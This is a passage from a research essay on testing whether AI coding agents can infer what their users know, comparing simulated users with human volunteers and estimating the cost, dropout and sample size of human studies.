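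Real users also skim what agents write. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while adults read about five, so ten minutes of output would take more than an hour to read. It also cites a study of over 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning, and said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. An agent with perfect recall could therefore still leave its user mistaken, which is a good reason to question half the volunteers after they have read its messages.

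*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which people described skimming summaries and turning to something else while an agent worked, including one who scrolled through YouTube. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent, and many were highly confident despite missing faults that no test had flagged. A realistic simulated Maya would also need to be confident about work whose faults she had missed.

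*COGENT* (2026) partly simulates skimming. Its simulated user has a limited working memory and reasons only from the part of the screen it is attending to. Most simulated users have no such limits, and researchers often judge them by how close to perfect they are. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), for instance, calls its simulated user reliable because only 4 of its 312 replies were incorrect. That low error rate is useful if the user's job is to answer the agent's questions, but it leaves almost no mistakes with which to test whether the agent can tell what its partner has wrong.

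Simulated users can also make agents look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, who were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. Rewriting one simulator's instructions to correct these differences made some of its habits more human but made it less like people overall. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, partly because they ask more questions and are more polite.

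For the database test, a simulated Maya is still useful if the researchers decide what she has read and fix her answers accordingly. The answer key is then exact, and the test shows whether the agent can infer what she knows from evidence of what she saw. It can't show whether the agent can predict what a real person would forget or confuse.

### What would it cost to use people?

Published costs are for short sessions. Leong and colleagues paid $8 for a session, which lasted a median of about 14 minutes, or roughly $35 an hour. Wang and colleagues paid $20 for a session of up to an hour. There seem to be no published figures for comparable studies that last most of a day.

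To measure recall to within about 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 96 gaps, or 32 volunteers with three gaps each. The true number is higher because gaps that share a volunteer and an agent aren't independent. Paying 32 people $20 to $35 an hour from 9:00 to 15:30 would cost between $4,160 and $7,280. But Maya is away for most of the day, so the volunteers could work for just an hour in the morning and half an hour in the afternoon, which would reduce the cost to between $960 and $1,680. These rates are for members of the public, and people who can manage a database would probably expect more.

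Dropout is a bigger worry than cost. Ten of Wang and colleagues' 50 participants didn't finish all the tasks within the hour, and a test with a gap of several hours could lose more. Those who don't return may be the people with the busiest days, who would also have forgotten the most. Longer studies are feasible, though, since *HorizonBench* includes data from 160 people whose preferences researchers followed for 13 weeks.

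Researchers would also have to give up the common safeguard of excluding participants who fail attention checks. Leong and colleagues excluded 40 of their 241 participants for this reason. That makes sense in a study of memory, but a test of partner models needs the people who weren't paying attention.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the agents rank in the same order both times. When the test measures partner models, the human sessions should include many facts that people are likely to misremember, because a simulated Maya is least like a real one on those facts.
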